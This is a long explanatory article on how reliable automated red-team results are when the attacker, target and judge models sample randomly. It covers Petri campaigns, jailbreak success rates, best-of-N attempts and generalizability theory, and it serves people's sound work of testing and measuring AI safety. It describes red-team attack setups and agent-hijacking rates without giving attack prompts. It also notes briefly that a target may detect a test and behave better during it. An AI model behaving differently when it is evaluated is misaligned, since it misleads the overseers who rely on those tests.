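# How reliable are automated red-team results when the attacking agents are stochastic?

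## What an automated red-team test is and where chance enters

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. Testers first red-teamed AI models by hand, writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and reading the responses. Automated red-teaming gives most of that work to other AI models. An attacker model tries to make the model under test, called the target, misbehave. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the attempt worked. Developers and government institutes run such tests on new models.

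All three models produce their text partly by chance, so two runs of the same test under the same settings may find different weaknesses. How much this matters depends on where chance enters, which is easiest to see by following a single attempt from beginning to end.

### One campaign, from goal to score

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is a well-documented example. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses it. Petri comes with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a software package with more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 dimensions on which a judge can score the target.

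A campaign starts with a goal, which is one harmful behaviour that the attacker should try to bring about. (Petri's term for this is "seed instruction", which is unrelated to a random seed.) In the running example of Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the goal is a short paragraph telling the attacker to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it, and to see whether the target will support irrational plans. The attacker uses that paragraph to plan the conversation. It writes a system message, the standing instructions that the target reads before the conversation, and declares any tools the scenario needs. Then it sends an opening message. In this example, the user has been awake for two days and wants help emptying a savings account tonight and driving to Nevada.

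The target replies based only on what the attacker has staged. The attacker reads the reply, then writes the next message or invents a tool call's result. It can also rewind to an earlier point and try something else. For example, if the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the attacker can go back, leave out the savings and ask about a spontaneous road trip. The whole abandoned branch stays in the attacker's context but is removed from the target's. The exchange continues until the attacker stops or reaches the turn limit, 30 by default.

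The judge then reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores each dimension from 1 to 10 with written reasons. For the Nevada conversation, Meridian Labs gives typical scores of 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being tested. The tester has to pick a cut-off to turn these scores into successes or failures. With a cut-off of 5, this campaign succeeded on sycophancy and failed on concerning behaviour.

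An older and simpler design uses a fixed list of attack prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define its parts as a set of harmful prompts, a target that responds to each, and a judge that maps every response to 0 or 1. If the tester freezes the prompts beforehand, a rerun sends the same text, and only the target and the judge can vary. When the target uses real tools, timing can vary too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) used fixed attack templates against agents that operate a web browser, and the remaining randomness came from the provider's sampling and from small delays that shifted when a screenshot was taken relative to the attack. A fixed list can't follow up on a half-hearted refusal, which is why testers want an adaptive attacker.

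### Where chance gets in

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The attacker is also a language model, so chance affects its plan, including who the imaginary user is, how the first message opens, and whether it presses on after a refusal or rewinds. In Petri, chance also affects the tool results, because the attacker invents them. When the target uses real tools, the environment is a separate source of variation.

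The target also samples its replies, so it may refuse a message in one conversation and comply with the same message in the next, even though the model hasn't changed. Testers can isolate this randomness by replaying a finished attack several times without altering it.

Wording introduces a different kind of chance. It isn't drawn at random, but a tester writes one version of the goal and could have written a dozen others that ask for the same thing. The wording also affects how much the attacker has to improvise. While revising the scenarios for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers found that missing context or vague framing often led the attacker to fill in details unrealistically, and they fixed many scenarios by adding concrete background.

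The judge also introduces chance. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) illustrates this with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline. If the judge labels each borderline response harmful half the time, one pass over the ten can yield a success rate of 100% and the next 70%, with the same attacks and the same responses.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes the model always take its most probable token, but this does not always make its verdicts repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues got perfectly stable results this way with small judge models run on their own hardware. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four larger judges compare pairs of answers through a cloud service, ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The judges were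 assessing the quality of ordinary answers, so these rates do not carry over directly to safety judgements, although the mechanism does.

The difference probably comes from the serving software. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large open model for 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, and when two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks.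 With arithmetic routines that ignore batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower.

Few testers have that option, because hosted services currently offer no guarantee of determinism, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some reasoning models don't let testers control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, cites DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, where setting the temperature to zero causes no error but has no effect.

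Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures. A target that complies with a request 40% of the time under normal sampling may refuse it every time at temperature zero, so the test would miss a real weakness. An attacker at temperature zero would try roughly the same plan over and over.

### How a small difference grows

Changing one token matters more for an agent than in a single question and answer, where it often has no important effect, because each of the agent's steps builds on the last. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file and failed the task, while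 the second searched the whole directory and solved it. Over all 500 problems, the best and worst of ten identically configured runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the setup, and temperature zero did not narrow the gap.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate office software, found the most variation between runs on tasks spanning several applications and the least on simple tasks. This fits the idea that each decision is another chance for runs to diverge.

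Those agents were working against mostly static software. In a red-team campaign, the target is a second model, and each of its replies changes the attacker's next move. If the target answers the Nevada message with a firm warning, the attacker rewinds and tries the road trip. If a slightly different random draw leads the target to answer warmly and only suggest some sleep first, the attacker has no reason to rewind and presses on with the savings. The two conversations differ from the second turn onward because of chance variation in the target's first reply.

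When identical attacks produce different results, it is hard to tell whether the variation came from the attacker, the target or the judge. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three identical repeats of an AI-driven attack in each of six combinations of target and condition. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points, and the paper attributes all of it to the attacker's dialogue. The judge can be ruled out because the scoring followed mechanically from the target's tool calls, but the repeats alone cannot separate the effect of the attacker's sampling from that of the target's. The success rates also appear to come from very few tasks, perhaps six or ten per condition, in which case a single changed outcome would move the rate by 10 points or more.

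Conversations that diverge can still end the same way, because an attacker that can try again may recover from a bad opening. Monteuuis and colleagues found that attacks that refine a prompt step by step varied less between attacker seeds than an attack that tries random variants. This is weak evidence, since their test set had only ten prompts. Testers have to measure whether adaptivity makes results more or less stable for the tool they are using.

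### Putting numbers on the variation

The usual summary of a red-team test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. Suppose a tester runs one campaign on each of 40 goals and 12 succeed, a rate of 30%. The tester repeats the whole run four times with the same settings and counts 9, 15, 11 and 13 successes, or rates of 22.5%, 37.5%, 27.5% and 32.5%.

The variance measures how far such results scatter. It is the sum of each rate's squared distance from the mean (30%), divided by one less than the number of runs, which gives 125 / 4 = 31.25. Its square root is the standard deviation, 5.6 percentage points, which describes the scatter of single runs. The standard error describes the uncertainty of an estimate, and for the mean of all five runs it is 5.6 / √5, or 2.5 points.

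A tester who has only the first run must estimate the standard error with the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of campaigns. For this run, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 7.2 points. The tester can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Wilson's method, which is more reliable than a plain "plus or minus" range when rates are close to 0 or 100%, gives an interval of 18% to 45%.

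The formula gives 7.2 points and the reruns only 5.6, partly because five runs give a rough estimate. The formula also includes the variation that would come from choosing different goals, some easy and some nearly hopeless, because it treats the 40 goals as a random sample from all those the tester might have used. The reruns kept the same 40, so they leave that variation out.

The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but often they are not. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 181 scenarios once with each of two attacker models and had three judges score every transcript, which makes 1,086 scores per target. Three scores of the same conversation provide less information than scores of three separate conversations. And because each attacker model ran each scenario only once, a gap between the two on a given scenario could reflect either a lasting difference between them or chance.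 Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, addresses this kind of problem by splitting the variance of a score among its sources.

If the pass mark in the 40-goal example is a success rate below 25%, the target fails on the first run and passes on the second, even though it hasn't changed.

### Reliability and validity

All of this concerns reliability, which is whether the result would recur. Validity is whether the test measures safety in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately silly definition that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A test built on that definition would be precise but useless for measuring safety.

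Real judges can have the same fault in a milder form. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how consistently language models judge pairs of answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when the comparisons were repeated, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Both also favoured answers based on their position in the pair. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. More runs would not have removed this bias. A target that detects the test and behaves better during it poses a similar problem, because it may do so in every run.

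Some uses of red-teaming don't depend on reliability. Anthropic points out that individual cases of concerning behaviour are informative whatever the summary scores are. If a transcript shows the target helping with something dangerous, a clean second run doesn't change the fact that it helped. Rates, rankings and passes do depend on reliability. Another team could pick a different capable attacker model, word the goals differently, allow 20 turns instead of 30, use another strong judge and run everything on a busier day. Each of those choices would be as defensible as the original one, but the team might reach a different verdict.

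## Choosing the claim the test has to support

How much these choices matter depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A red-team result can support four kinds of claim: an attack on the target exists, attacks succeed at a given rate, that rate is below a threshold, or one target is safer than another. Chance has little effect on the first kind of claim but can easily reverse the last, so it helps to choose the claim before deciding how many campaigns to run.

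### What each claim needs

A tester needs only one verified success to show that an attack exists. Verifying it means ruling out a mistake by the judge, usually by having a person read the transcript. If the same attack then works in only one replay out of fifty, the weakness is rare but real. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if the testing procedure has a 5% probability of raising a false alarm, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the target is capable of the harmful output by 1/0.05, or 20. A test without successes barely changes those odds, because a target that produces the output very rarely would probably pass too.

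A claim about a rate is harder to support, because the tester has to specify the goals, the number of attempts at each and what counts as success, and then give a confidence interval. Testers can easily overcount trials. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, so a 30-turn Petri campaign also counts as one. Kaur's example of an ambiguous rate comes from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, where 4 of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of responses that were more harmful than the refusal. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that would describe the risk to users, who receive individual responses.

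The rate may also describe either the goals in the test alone or a larger population of similar goals. A claim about the larger population needs a wider interval. NIST, the US standards institute, estimates the two separately, as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

To support a claim that the rate is below a threshold, the whole interval has to lie below that threshold. The second run in the earlier 40-goal example passed with 9 successes, but Wilson's interval for 9 out of 40 goes from 12% to 38%, so the run doesn't show that the true rate is under the 25% pass mark. Showing that would take four or fewer successes out of 40.

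Comparing two targets is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. If attacks succeed on 12 of 40 goals against one target and 6 of 40 against another, the difference is 15 points. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is 9.2 points, which is too large to conclude that the second target is safer. Kaur's figures show that when harm is rare, comparing two models takes far more prompts than ruling out a given harm rate for one. About 300 independent prompts without a success are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

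### When two success rates are comparable

Extra prompts only help if the two success rates measure the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that they often don't. An observed success rate estimates a probability, which statisticians call the estimand, that depends on the goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Anyone who concludes from two success rates that one target is safer makes a claim about the estimands.

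Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a claim. The estimands must be quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. In their analogy of a drug trial, comparing the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one would lack coherence, however large the trial was. If the doctors compared both groups at three years but recorded some of the deaths wrongly, the problem would be validity.

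A poor choice of goals can make a test invalid. Chu and colleagues (2024) assessed 17 jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, and reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. One prompt clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine.

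A comparison between two targets can also be wrong because of the judge, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose half of all attempts truly succeed against each target, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first target, it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the expected measured success rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%, or 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The second target looks much less safe, although the true rates are identical. This happens in practice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, includes a comparison in which the choice of judge changed which model appeared more robust.

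Failures of coherence are harder to notice, because the mismatched quantities are all called "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues tested their own attack method and an established one, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. For GCG, they took one response per goal. For their own method, they sampled 392 responses per goal (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the goal as a success if the judge called that response harmful. The resulting rate is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, which Chouldechova and colleagues call top-1 scoring. If a single response to some goal is harmful 1% of the time, 392 responses will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. The gap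 between 89% and 31% may therefore be very weak evidence about which method is better.

To isolate the effect of the sampling settings, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per goal under each setting, for 100 goals. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the top-1 rate over 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, a single response became less likely to succeed on many goals, while on others it went from practically no chance of success to a small chance, which made at least one success in 49 responses more likely.

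Chu and colleagues allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but gave the baseline, the plain request, only one. That baseline succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak clearly ought to beat repeating the plain request before anyone calls it an advance.

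### How the number of attempts changes the quantity

An example shows why repetition has such uneven effects. Suppose two targets each have a one-shot success rate of 10%, meaning that one attempt at a randomly chosen goal succeeds 10% of the time. Against target A, an attempt at any goal has a 10% chance of success. Against target B, attempts at one goal in ten always succeed, and attempts at the rest always fail.

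Now the attacker gets ten independent attempts per goal, and one success is enough. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Every goal against A has p = 0.1, so the success rate rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%. Against B, one goal in ten always succeeds and the rest always fail, so the rate stays at 10%.

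| Attempts per goal | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 10% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 10% |

The 10% and 65.1% figures for target A measure different quantities, so neither is more accurate than the other. A tester who makes one attempt at each of ten thousand goals will get an extremely precise estimate of the 10% but learn nothing about the 65.1%. The number of attempts is part of the definition of each quantity, like the three years in a three-year survival rate. When the attacker can rewind, as Petri's can, the turn limit is also part of the definition, because one campaign may then contain several attempts.

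The number of attempts can also change which of two targets looks more vulnerable. Suppose each attempt against A has an independent 10% chance of success on every goal, while B always fails to resist one goal in five and always resists the rest. B would look twice as vulnerable as A after one attempt, but A would look worse from the third attempt on. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a similar reversal in real models. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. With one response per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled at temperature 1, Llama was the safer of the two until about 1,000 responses per request, but after 10,000 it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, compared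 with 63.9% for Qwen.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods against GPT-4.1-mini on 159 goals. The method that was weaker on one attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the other method.

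Most real targets probably lie somewhere between A and B. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes attempts to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If every case had been equally vulnerable, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to practically 100%, so some cases must have been close to immune.

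*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spread of one-shot success rates across goals determines how the average success rate rises with more attempts. The chance of at least one success rises quickly for each individual goal, but the average rises slowly if enough goals have a tiny chance of success per attempt. A test with one attempt per goal can't reveal this spread, because it would produce about four successes on 40 goals against either A or B. Making several attempts at each goal gives the tester both the one-shot rate and some idea of what repeated attempts would achieve.

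Predicting success rates for far more attempts than were made is riskier. Putting each goal's observed rate into the formula treats a goal with no success in 100 attempts as impossible. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the goals' success rates. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 when using the observed rates directly. Their model implies a power law, in which the share of goals still unbroken shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of attempts doubles. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law, so predictions well outside the tested range deserve some distrust.

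### Reporting every configuration

Attack methods also have settings, such as the instructions given to the attacker or the number of rounds it may use, and papers often report only the configuration that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the success rate of every configuration tested and two summary measures. Variant sensitivity is the best rate minus the mean, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeded.

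They tried nine configurations of one attack, PAIR, and 36 of another, bijection learning, on 100 goals.

| Attack | Target | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
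| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The last row is the most striking because a reader who saw only the best rate would think that 83% of the goals were out of reach, yet some configuration succeeded on 43% of them.

Both measures need careful reading, though. Variant sensitivity depends on which configurations the tester includes. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Without those 24, the mean rises to 8.1% and variant sensitivity drops from 0.84 to 0.52, even though the attack and the target are the same. Union coverage has the same problem as top-1 scoring, because 36 configurations are also 36 attempts. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between the best rate and union coverage as a sign that different configurations break different goals. They didn't run the best configuration 36 times for comparison, so they can't tell how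 much of the gap comes from repeated attempts rather than variety. The proposal is still good, since anyone who has the results for each goal can look into this, which they couldn't do with only a single best rate.

### Averages and worst cases

Real adversaries don't choose configurations at random but look for an attack that works and use it, so it is fair to object that only the best rate matters, not the mean. Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate is meaningful, but answer that it describes only the strongest single configuration. An adversary whose favourite attack fails on some goal can switch to another. The objection therefore supports reporting union coverage, or success over as many attempts as an adversary could make.

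A maximum is also harder to measure than an average. If 36 configurations all have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries each on 100 goals, the highest score will be about 16% by chance. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best attack on one set of goals and measuring its success on another. CAISI did much the same with the UK's AI Security Institute, developing new attacks on a random subset of the agent's ordinary tasks and then measuring them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Even so, 81% is only the best that this team managed in the time it had. A tester's maximum shows that an adversary can do at least that well, but a better attacker may achieve a higher rate.

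A maximum is the right quantity when an adversary can retry easily and needs only one success, or when one person can find a working attack and publish it for everyone else. Expressing it as effort may be more useful. In an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy), UK AISI describes a developer who estimates how much work malicious users would need to get past the safeguards. One of Feng and colleagues' attacks, for example, needed 484 attempts per goal to succeed on 95% of the goals against Llama-3.1-8B.

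The average failure rate is the right measure when nobody is searching for a prompt that makes the model fail. Real users like the one in the Nevada scenario don't try fifty wordings to find one that makes the model agree, so the test should measure how often the model fails them. The one-shot average also fits an adversary who gets only one try, for instance because the provider blocks the account after the first suspicious message.

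A behaviour with a tiny average probability per query can still become almost certain to occur when enough people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between the risk from the single worst query and aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour when each gets one response. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the aggregate risk is 63% a day.

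A plain average over goals gives each goal the same weight. The 57% average in CAISI's test combined sending a harmless email to a stranger with stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason.

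## Generalizability theory: splitting the variance of a score

Once a tester has settled on a claim, they need to know how much the score behind it could have varied for reasons unrelated to the target. Five reruns with one wording of the goals and one judge show how much the success rate varies between runs, but not how much it would change with another wording or judge. With generalizability theory, the tester can use one set of data to estimate how much each of these sources adds to the variance, and then predict how reliable a test with more wordings, campaigns or judges would be before running it.

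### Where the method comes from

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in a 1963 psychology article subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". With Harinder Nanda, they expanded it into a 1972 monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers date the theory from that book, according to *Generalizability Theory References*, Brennan and Liao's 2020 bibliography of more than 300 works. Recent papers on AI evaluation usually cite Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*.

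Generalizability theory liberalized classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus a single error term that covers every source of error. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, consider this too coarse, because a person's score depends on which version of the test they took, on what day and with which tester. Readers can't tell from a single reliability figure which of these matters most.

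They illustrate the alternative with a 1978 study of disaster survivors by Gleser, Green and Winget. Two interviewers independently questioned each of 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety and other symptoms. For anxiety, the variance due to lasting differences between survivors was 1.84. The variance due to the two interviewers getting different information from different survivors was 1.82. Disagreement between the raters about particular survivors contributed only 0.27. The reliability of the anxiety scores was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each.

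The researchers would have missed the main problem if they had only checked whether two raters agreed about the same interviews. In automated red-teaming, the attacker corresponds to the interviewer and the judge to the rater, so having three judges score each transcript can't show how much the outcome depended on the attacker.

### Deciding what counts as error

The tester first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the tester wants to compare using the scores. In a red-team test, this is usually the target. Any other condition that could have been different, such as the phrasing, the attacker seed, the judge or the goals, is a facet.

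The tester also has to decide which conditions would have been equally acceptable, and these form the universe of admissible observations. The 1972 monograph, which Shavelson and Webb quote, justifies this by noting that any score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A target's average over the universe is its universe score. This replaces the true score of the classical theory and changes if the tester defines the universe differently.

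Statistics can't determine what belongs in the universe. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate texts, points out that a rewording which adds a new criterion is a different instrument. In the Nevada scenario, "awake for two days" and "hasn't slept since Tuesday" could be two phrasings of one goal, but a version in which the user's doctor has approved the trip would be a different goal. Nearly identical phrasings cause the opposite problem by making the test look less sensitive to wording than it is.

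Facets can be crossed or nested. Phrasing is crossed with targets if the tester uses the same phrasings against every target. Attacker seeds can be crossed with targets only if the tester can fix the attacker's sampling, so that seed 7 starts from the same plan and opening message each time. Most hosted services don't allow this, so each target gets its own independent campaigns and the seeds are nested within targets.

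A facet is random if the conditions in the test represent others like them, and fixed if the claim covers only those conditions. For example, goals are a random facet if the reported rate is for all goals of that kind, and a fixed facet if it is only for the 40 goals in the test.

A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates the variance due to each facet and each combination of facets, preferably using a crossed design so that each can be estimated separately. A decision study, or D-study, then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs. The D-study may also narrow the universe of generalization, for example by fixing the judge.

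### The components of a score

Suppose that a tester runs the same 40 goals against several targets, with several phrasings and attacker seeds, and repeats each combination. One score is the success rate of one run. With t for the target, w for the phrasing (wording), s for the attacker seed and r for the run, the model is:

score = μ + t + w + s + tw + ts + ws + tws + r

Here μ is the average over all targets and conditions, and every other term is a deviation from it. The term t is how much more or less vulnerable a target is than average. A phrasing that makes attacks easier against every target has a positive w. Terms with two or three letters are interactions, which are effects of a combination that its parts don't explain. If an opening message makes attacks more successful against one target but less successful against another, the difference goes into ts.

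The last term, r, is the variation that remains when the target, phrasing and seed all stay the same. It includes variation from the target's sampling, inconsistency in the judge, small numerical differences from the serving software, and anything the statistical model leaves out. Runs are nested within each combination of target, phrasing and seed because run 3 against one target does not correspond to run 3 against another.

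If the effects are independent, the variance of a score is the sum of their variances, called the variance components. The values below, in squared percentage points, are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Component | Source of the variation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(t) | Lasting differences between targets | 100 |
| σ²(w) | Some phrasings work better against all targets | 16 |
| σ²(s) | Some seeds work better against all targets | 2 |
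| σ²(tw) | Some phrasings work better against particular targets | 20 |
| σ²(ts) | Some seeds work better against particular targets | 6 |
| σ²(ws) | Some seeds suit particular phrasings, whatever the target | 1 |
| σ²(tws) | Effects peculiar to one target, phrasing and seed | 4 |
| σ²(r) | Repeats of the same combination | 18 |

In the earlier 40-goal example, five runs with one phrasing had a variance of about 31. The invented values fit this, because the components that contribute to the variance between such runs, if each run also has a new attacker seed, are 2, 6, 1, 4 and 18, which add up to 31.

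### Rankings, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Suppose the tester averages each target's score over n_w phrasings, n_s seeds and n_r runs of each combination. The absolute error, Δ, is the difference between this average and the target's universe score, μ + t, so it contains every term except μ and t. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so each variance component is divided by the number of conditions it was averaged over.

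For a ranking, only the distances between targets matter. If every target faces the same phrasings and seeds, subtracting one target's score from another's gives:

difference = (t₁ − t₂) + (t₁w − t₂w) + (t₁s − t₂s) + (t₁ws − t₂ws) + (r₁ − r₂)

The terms w, s and ws have dropped out, because they were the same for both targets. What remains is relative error, written δ, with variance:

σ²(δ) = σ²(tw)/n_w + σ²(ts)/n_s + σ²(tws)/(n_w × n_s) + σ²(r)/(n_w × n_s × n_r)

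The absolute error variance adds the shared effects back in:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(w)/n_w + σ²(s)/n_s + σ²(ws)/(n_w × n_s)

Relative and absolute error each have their own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, used for rankings, is Eρ² = σ²(t) / (σ²(t) + σ²(δ)). The dependability coefficient, used for absolute levels, is Φ = σ²(t) / (σ²(t) + σ²(Δ)). Both range from 0 to 1. With the invented values and a single run, the relative error variance is 20 + 6 + 4 + 18 = 48 and the absolute error variance is 48 + 16 + 2 + 1 = 67. This gives Eρ² = 0.68 and Φ = 0.60.

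Suppose two targets have universe scores of 22% and 30%, and a target passes if its rate is below 25%. A phrasing that adds 4 points to every target's rate moves them to 26% and 34%. The 8-point gap and the ranking are unchanged, but the first target now fails when it should pass. If a phrasing adds 10 points to the first target's rate only, the rates become 32% and 30%. This interaction makes the first target fail and also reverses the ranking. Using more phrasings makes interactions smaller on average, but comparing targets does not remove them.

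The shared effects cancel only if the targets are tested under the same conditions. If two laboratories each test one target with their own phrasings and seeds, the difference between the scores includes both absolute errors. In the example, the standard deviation of the error in the difference is then 11.6 points, compared with 9.8 in a crossed test. If the targets share phrasings but each has its own attacker seeds, the phrasing effects still cancel but the seed effects do not, so σ²(s) and σ²(ws) become part of the relative error.

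In the 40-goal example, the mean of the five reruns had a standard error of 2.5 points, which is correct for the one phrasing they used. If any of several phrasings would have been acceptable, σ²(w) and σ²(tw) also count as error, and rerunning the same phrasing doesn't reduce them. By the same formulas, the absolute error variance is then 16 + 20 + 31/5 = 42.2, and the standard error is 6.5 points.

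Shared effects and interactions can both be large in real tests. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran SimpleAudit, an open-source tool similar to Petri, on eight Norwegian safety scenarios, with ten reruns of each combination. The target influenced the score most (partial η² of 0.52), followed by the attacker model (0.28) and the judge (0.25). Partial η² divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the three values don't add up to 1. They argue that the judges mostly disagreed about how severe the transcripts were overall, a difference that cancels when one judge scores both targets, whereas changing the attacker altered the gaps between targets. This seems plausible, because their more capable judges usually differed by no more than one step on a five-step scale. But their statistical model had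 no interaction terms, and they say they didn't measure how much of the judges' influence cancels.

A small main effect can also hide a large interaction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that organises a model's calls and tools. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Yet on one sycophancy benchmark, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Judged only by average effects, this scaffold would seem to hardly matter on that benchmark.

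### Why agreement between runs can mislead

Kishore demonstrates the whole procedure on simulated data. The objects of measurement are 120 short texts by learners of English. Three language models rate each text from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs per combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore chose the variances and generated the ratings from them, so the results illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real models.

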